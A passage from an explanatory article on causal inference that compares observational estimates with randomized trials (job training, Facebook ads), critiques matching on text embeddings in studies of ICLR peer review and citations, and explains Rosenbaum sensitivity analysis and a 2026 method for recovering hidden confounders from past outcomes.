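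When trimming the sample, Imbens and Xu decided whom to keep using the trial's own control group, which most analysts lack, as well as the participants and the survey men.

Even where the estimated average effect was right, the estimates for particular kinds of men were wrong. The trial estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817, depending on a man's covariates. With the full CPS sample as the comparison, the estimates ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, and more than a quarter of the participants had negative estimates. Trimming narrowed the range and made the two sets of estimates roughly agree.

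### Placebo tests on earlier earnings

A placebo test applies the same method to an outcome that the treatment can't have affected. The training took place after 1975, so a sound comparison should find no effect on 1975 earnings. Imbens and Xu removed 1975 earnings and employment from the covariates and repeated the analysis. The estimated effect was close to zero with the trial's own controls, but every method estimated a large negative effect when the controls were men from the surveys, even in the CPS sample, where matching had worked well for 1978 earnings.

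This result has two possible explanations. Earnings in 1975 may be an important confounder, which would not bias the main analysis because its covariates include them. Or the participants may differ from the survey men in something unrecorded, such as perseverance, which would bias the main analysis too. Imbens and Xu warn that the accurate CPS estimates may have given researchers false confidence. Both samples fail the test, so an analyst without the trial couldn't have known that the CPS estimate was about right and the trimmed PSID estimates were not.

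Passing a placebo test is more reassuring when the placebo outcome closely resembles the real one. Imbens and Xu give the example of a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, which recorded six years of earnings before the win. Earlier earnings probably reflect most of what drives later earnings, and the placebo tests in this survey found no sign of confounding. The placebo estimate also has to be precise, because an interval from −$5,000 to $5,000 includes zero but would hardly rule out a bias the size of the training effect.

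### Advertising on Facebook

In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) compared observational estimates with the results of 663 randomized advertising experiments on Facebook. In each experiment, Facebook withheld the ads from a random control group. To imitate a campaign without a trial, they set that group aside and compared users who saw the ads with eligible users who did not. They had more than 5,000 features per user, and the median experiment included about 7.3 million users.

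One of their methods estimates propensity scores with a neural network, sorts users into 100 groups by score, and compares exposed with unexposed users within each group. In an earlier study of Facebook ads, grouping users this way gave similar results to matching them on the score. The other method, double machine learning, combines the propensity score with a model of the outcome. The table shows the median lift, the percentage by which the ads raised the share of exposed users who took an action.

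| Type of action | Randomized trial | Propensity groups | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

Suppose 1.05% of the exposed users buy something and 1.00% would have done so without the ad, so the true lift is 5%. An estimated lift of 64% means that only 0.64% of the supposedly comparable users bought something, which is about a third below the rate for the exposed users had they not seen the ad.

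Grouping by propensity score came closer to the trial's result than an unadjusted comparison in 81% to 87% of cases, depending on the type of action. But it removed at least half of the error in only about 40% of cases.

With millions of users per experiment, sampling noise is a poor explanation for errors this large. Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to the data than to the models. Facebook chooses which ad to show through an auction that depends partly on predictions about the user at that moment, and it doesn't keep all the data from each auction. Someone who starts looking for running shoes today may see a shoe ad today, and last month's purchases might not reveal that interest.

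Both methods did better in campaigns aimed at new customers than in those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They also did better when fewer people would have acted without the ad, and when a smaller share of eligible users had seen it, which left more unexposed users to compare with.

The job-training data had the opposite weakness to the ad data. The men in the surveys were very different from the participants, but the covariates included earnings from two earlier years. Matching with one survey gave an estimate close to the trial's, while the trimmed sample from the other gave estimates of the wrong sign. Knowing past earnings therefore wasn't always enough to reproduce the trial's result, just as comparing people from the same platform wasn't enough for the ads.

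### Documents matched by their embeddings

The studies that match documents have no randomized trial to check their estimates against. They use off-the-shelf representations, usually called embeddings, whereas Gat and colleagues trained an encoder around an adjustment set.

Zhang, Kennard and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Matching with Text Embeddings*, studied how hiding authors' names from reviewers affects papers' scores. ICLR, a machine learning conference, showed reviewers the names in 2017 and hid them in 2018. The mix of topics also differed between the two years and may have affected scores. To compare papers with similar content, the researchers matched them on embeddings of their titles and abstracts from SPECTER, a language model for scientific papers.

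The study matched each of the 490 papers from 2017 with up to ten of the 910 from 2018, within a cosine distance of 0.23, the lowest limit that left no 2017 paper unmatched. The estimated effect of hiding the names was −0.17 points on a ten-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to −0.05. Without matching, the estimate was −0.25.

To check the matches, three of the researchers looked at 100 titles from 2017. Each came with three titles from 2018, one chosen by embedding, one by propensity score and one at random, and the judges didn't know how each had been chosen. They preferred the embedding match 70% of the time, though all three matches could still have been poor. Asking judges to rate each pair on a fixed scale would help to show whether the preferred matches were good or only better than the alternatives.

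A larger problem is that the year completely determines the treatment. If reviewers became stricter in 2018, or if the conference attracted weaker papers as it nearly doubled in size, the estimate would include the effects of those changes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the embeddings may not measure a paper's quality or novelty. A placebo test could compare matched papers from two later years that both had double-blind review, because a change of policy couldn't explain any difference between them.

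Kumar, Jin and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much one paper contributes to the success of later ones in *CAUSALCITE*. The treatment is whether a later paper builds on the earlier one, and the outcome is the logarithm of the later paper's citation count. The embedding represents the research topic. The counterfactual is the weighted average outcome of up to ten papers from the same year that have similar titles and abstracts but don't build on the earlier paper.

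An abstract may also report results that the earlier paper made possible, which would be mediators. Kumar and colleagues therefore removed numbers and phrases such as "state-of-the-art" before computing the embeddings. They chose the embedding model by comparing its similarity rankings with human ones, and required matches to have a cosine similarity above 0.81. If no paper meets this threshold, they reason that the later paper must be highly original and set the counterfactual citations to zero, so a failure to find a match appears as a large effect.

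In 80% of cases, the resulting scores agreed with researchers' judgements about which references had significantly influenced their work, compared with 71% for citation counts. The scores also correlated more strongly with awards for papers of lasting importance (0.64, compared with 0.49 for citation counts). These tests support the score as a measure of importance, but they don't check whether the counterfactual estimates are accurate. Strong research groups may both adopt influential methods early and attract more citations, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that authorship could be a confounder.

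*Association between author metadata and acceptance* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses many more recorded covariates and studies whether area chairs, who make ICLR's final decisions, treat papers differently because of who wrote them. The treatment is the chair's perception of the authors, and the main comparison is between papers from institutions ranked in the top 30% and the rest. The researchers formed 1,585 pairs from 5,313 borderline submissions. They matched on topic, represented by the SPECTER embedding, and on reviewers' ratings, the tone of the reviews, keywords, and the numbers of figures and references.

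They checked the pairs with a balance table, which lists the average of each covariate in both groups. After matching, all but one of the differences in averages were below a tenth of a standard deviation. They also trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and it did no better than chance could explain.

Chairs accepted 51.2% of the papers from top institutions and 53.7% of their matches. The odds ratio was 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.00. This is weak evidence that chairs favoured the papers from lower-ranked institutions. A second comparison between more widely separated institutions gave almost the same ratio, but its interval included 1.

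### What a close embedding leaves open

*Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (Veitch, Sridhar and Blei, 2019) assumes that adjusting for the full text removes confounding. An embedding of the text is then sufficient for estimating the average effect on the treated if it determines either the propensity score, as any balancing score does, or the two expected outcomes that Gui and Veitch later adjusted for. It can even discard information that predicts only the treatment or only the outcome, so Veitch and colleagues train their embeddings to predict both the treatment and the outcome.

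General-purpose embeddings have no such guarantee. Two abstracts on the same problem can have nearly identical embeddings even if one paper describes a careful experiment and the other a flawed one. The reviewers read the whole paper and may notice the flaw. Even a cosine similarity of 1 between the abstracts' embeddings wouldn't show that the two papers are equally good.

The similarity figure is also hard to interpret by itself. In the study by Chen and colleagues, matched papers had a median similarity of 0.80, but randomly drawn pairs had 0.71. Most of the apparent closeness is because all of these are machine learning papers.

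Human judges can notice differences that the embedding misses if they read the part of the text that contains them. The judges in the ICLR policy study saw only titles. Balance tables cover only recorded variables, and they report averages, in which opposite mismatches in different pairs cancel out.

Of these checks, only placebo outcomes can detect an unrecorded confounder. For the area chairs, an analyst could leave one reviewer's rating of each paper out of the matching and then compare those ratings within the matched pairs. The chair decides after the reviewers have rated the paper, so the decision can't have affected the omitted rating. If the omitted ratings were lower for papers from top institutions than for their matches, the paired papers would probably differ in quality.

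Such a difference could explain the surprising result. Reviewers aren't told who wrote a paper, but they can sometimes find out, for example from a version already posted online. If they then score papers from famous institutions generously, those papers will tend to be weaker than their matches with the same ratings. An area chair who judges only quality would then accept them less often, without any bias against famous institutions.

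### Sensitivity analysis

Rosenbaum's sensitivity analysis measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain a result. Suppose two papers in a pair have the same recorded covariates, and one of them comes from a top institution. Without hidden confounding, each is equally likely to be that paper. Rosenbaum allows their odds of treatment to differ by up to a factor $\Gamma$ (gamma), so the probability for either paper lies between

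$$\frac{1}{1+\Gamma} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}$$

At $\Gamma = 1$ there is no hidden confounding. At $\Gamma = 2$ the probability can range from one third to two thirds. The analyst tries different values of $\Gamma$ because it is unknown, unlike the related number that Melnychuk and colleagues estimated from recorded covariates.

For the area chairs, only the pairs with one acceptance and one rejection provide evidence. In 218 of these 396 pairs, the accepted paper came from the lower-ranked institution. If the authors' identity makes no difference and $\Gamma = 1$, the two papers in each pair are equally likely to be the accepted one. A split at least as uneven as 218 to 178 then has a probability of 0.050, the p-value that Chen and colleagues found.

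For larger values of $\Gamma$, the analysis assumes the worst case, in which the hidden confounder also predicts acceptance almost perfectly. The accepted paper then comes from the lower-ranked institution with probability $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$ in every pair. The table gives the resulting p-values, calculated with a normal approximation. The last column shows a stronger, invented result for comparison.

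| $\Gamma$ | Probability in the worst case | p-value for 218 of 396 | p-value for 264 of 396 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.05 | under 0.001 |
| 1.05 | 51.2% | 0.14 | under 0.001 |
| 1.2 | 54.5% | 0.88 | under 0.001 |
| 1.6 | 61.5% | 1 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 1 | 1 |

A hidden confounder that changes the odds by only 5% could raise the p-value for the real result to 0.14. At $\Gamma = 218/178$, or about 1.22, hidden confounding could account for the entire estimate. The invented result would remain significant up to a $\Gamma$ of about 1.6.

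Whether 1.05 is large depends on the subject, and the recorded covariates offer a rough guide. Before matching, the odds that a paper came from a top-30% institution were 2.9 times as high for papers submitted in 2017 as for those from the other years. A much weaker hidden variable could overturn the result, though it would also have to be strongly related to acceptance. Differences in quality between papers with the same ratings could plausibly meet both conditions. A result that survives a large $\Gamma$ can still be wrong, because the analysis doesn't measure how strong the hidden confounding is.

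### Recovering a hidden confounder from past behaviour

Sensitivity analysis shows how much a hidden confounder could bias an estimate, but it doesn't correct the bias. In *Balanced Twins* (June 2026), Ouali, Ghattas and colleagues try to correct it for data with a long record of each person's past outcomes. Their main example is electricity use. Households that volunteer for an energy-saving programme may care more about the environment or have less money, and both traits also affect how much electricity they use.

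A neural network compresses each household's consumption before the programme into a short representation and uses it to estimate the propensity score. A second network weights the non-participants so that their weighted combination resembles the participant in both representation and propensity score. The same weighted combination of their later consumption is the estimate of the participant's counterfactual consumption. The weights don't have to add up to 1.

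This can remove hidden confounding only if the past record reveals the hidden traits. Ouali and colleagues assume that some function $h$ recovers them to within a small error:

$$\|W - h(Y^{\text{pre}})\| \le \varepsilon_W$$

where $W$ is the hidden traits and $Y^{\text{pre}}$ is the record of past outcomes. It follows that two households with identical records can differ in $W$ by at most $2\varepsilon_W$. The method also requires that nothing outside $W$ confounds the comparison, that every value of $W$ occurs among both participants and non-participants, and that small changes in the record or in $W$ have only small effects on $h$ and the propensity score.

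Under these assumptions, the error in the estimated propensity score is at most

$$\varepsilon_P + 2L_g\varepsilon_W + 2L_gL_h\varepsilon_Y$$

Here $\varepsilon_P$ is the error of the network that predicts participation, and $\varepsilon_Y$ is the error in reconstructing the past record from the representation. The constants $L_g$ and $L_h$ limit how steeply the propensity score and the function $h$ can change. In the researchers' simulations, one hidden trait runs from 0 to 1 and $L_g$ is 1.25. If that trait can be recovered from the record to within 0.1, the middle term alone allows an error of 0.25 in the propensity score.

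An analyst can measure how well the network reconstructs past consumption, but can't measure $\varepsilon_W$ because $W$ is never observed. Also, the bound applies to the propensity score, not directly to the estimated effect.

Ouali and colleagues tested the method on data where the true effect was zero. They took intensive-care patients who had never received drugs to raise their blood pressure and falsely labeled some of them as treated, with a probability that depended on age. The method's confidence interval included zero, as it did in a similar test with electricity data. Two of the five competing methods also had intervals that included zero in both tests, but those intervals were wider.

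The researchers created the selection in both tests, so the results don't show whether past behaviour reflects people's real reasons for volunteering. The real programme offered households €50 to cut their winter electricity use by at least 5%. A household about to buy an electric car has a reason not to join, because its consumption will soon rise. Its past record may look exactly like that of a neighbour who joins and has no such plans, and matching the two would make the programme appear to save more electricity than it did.
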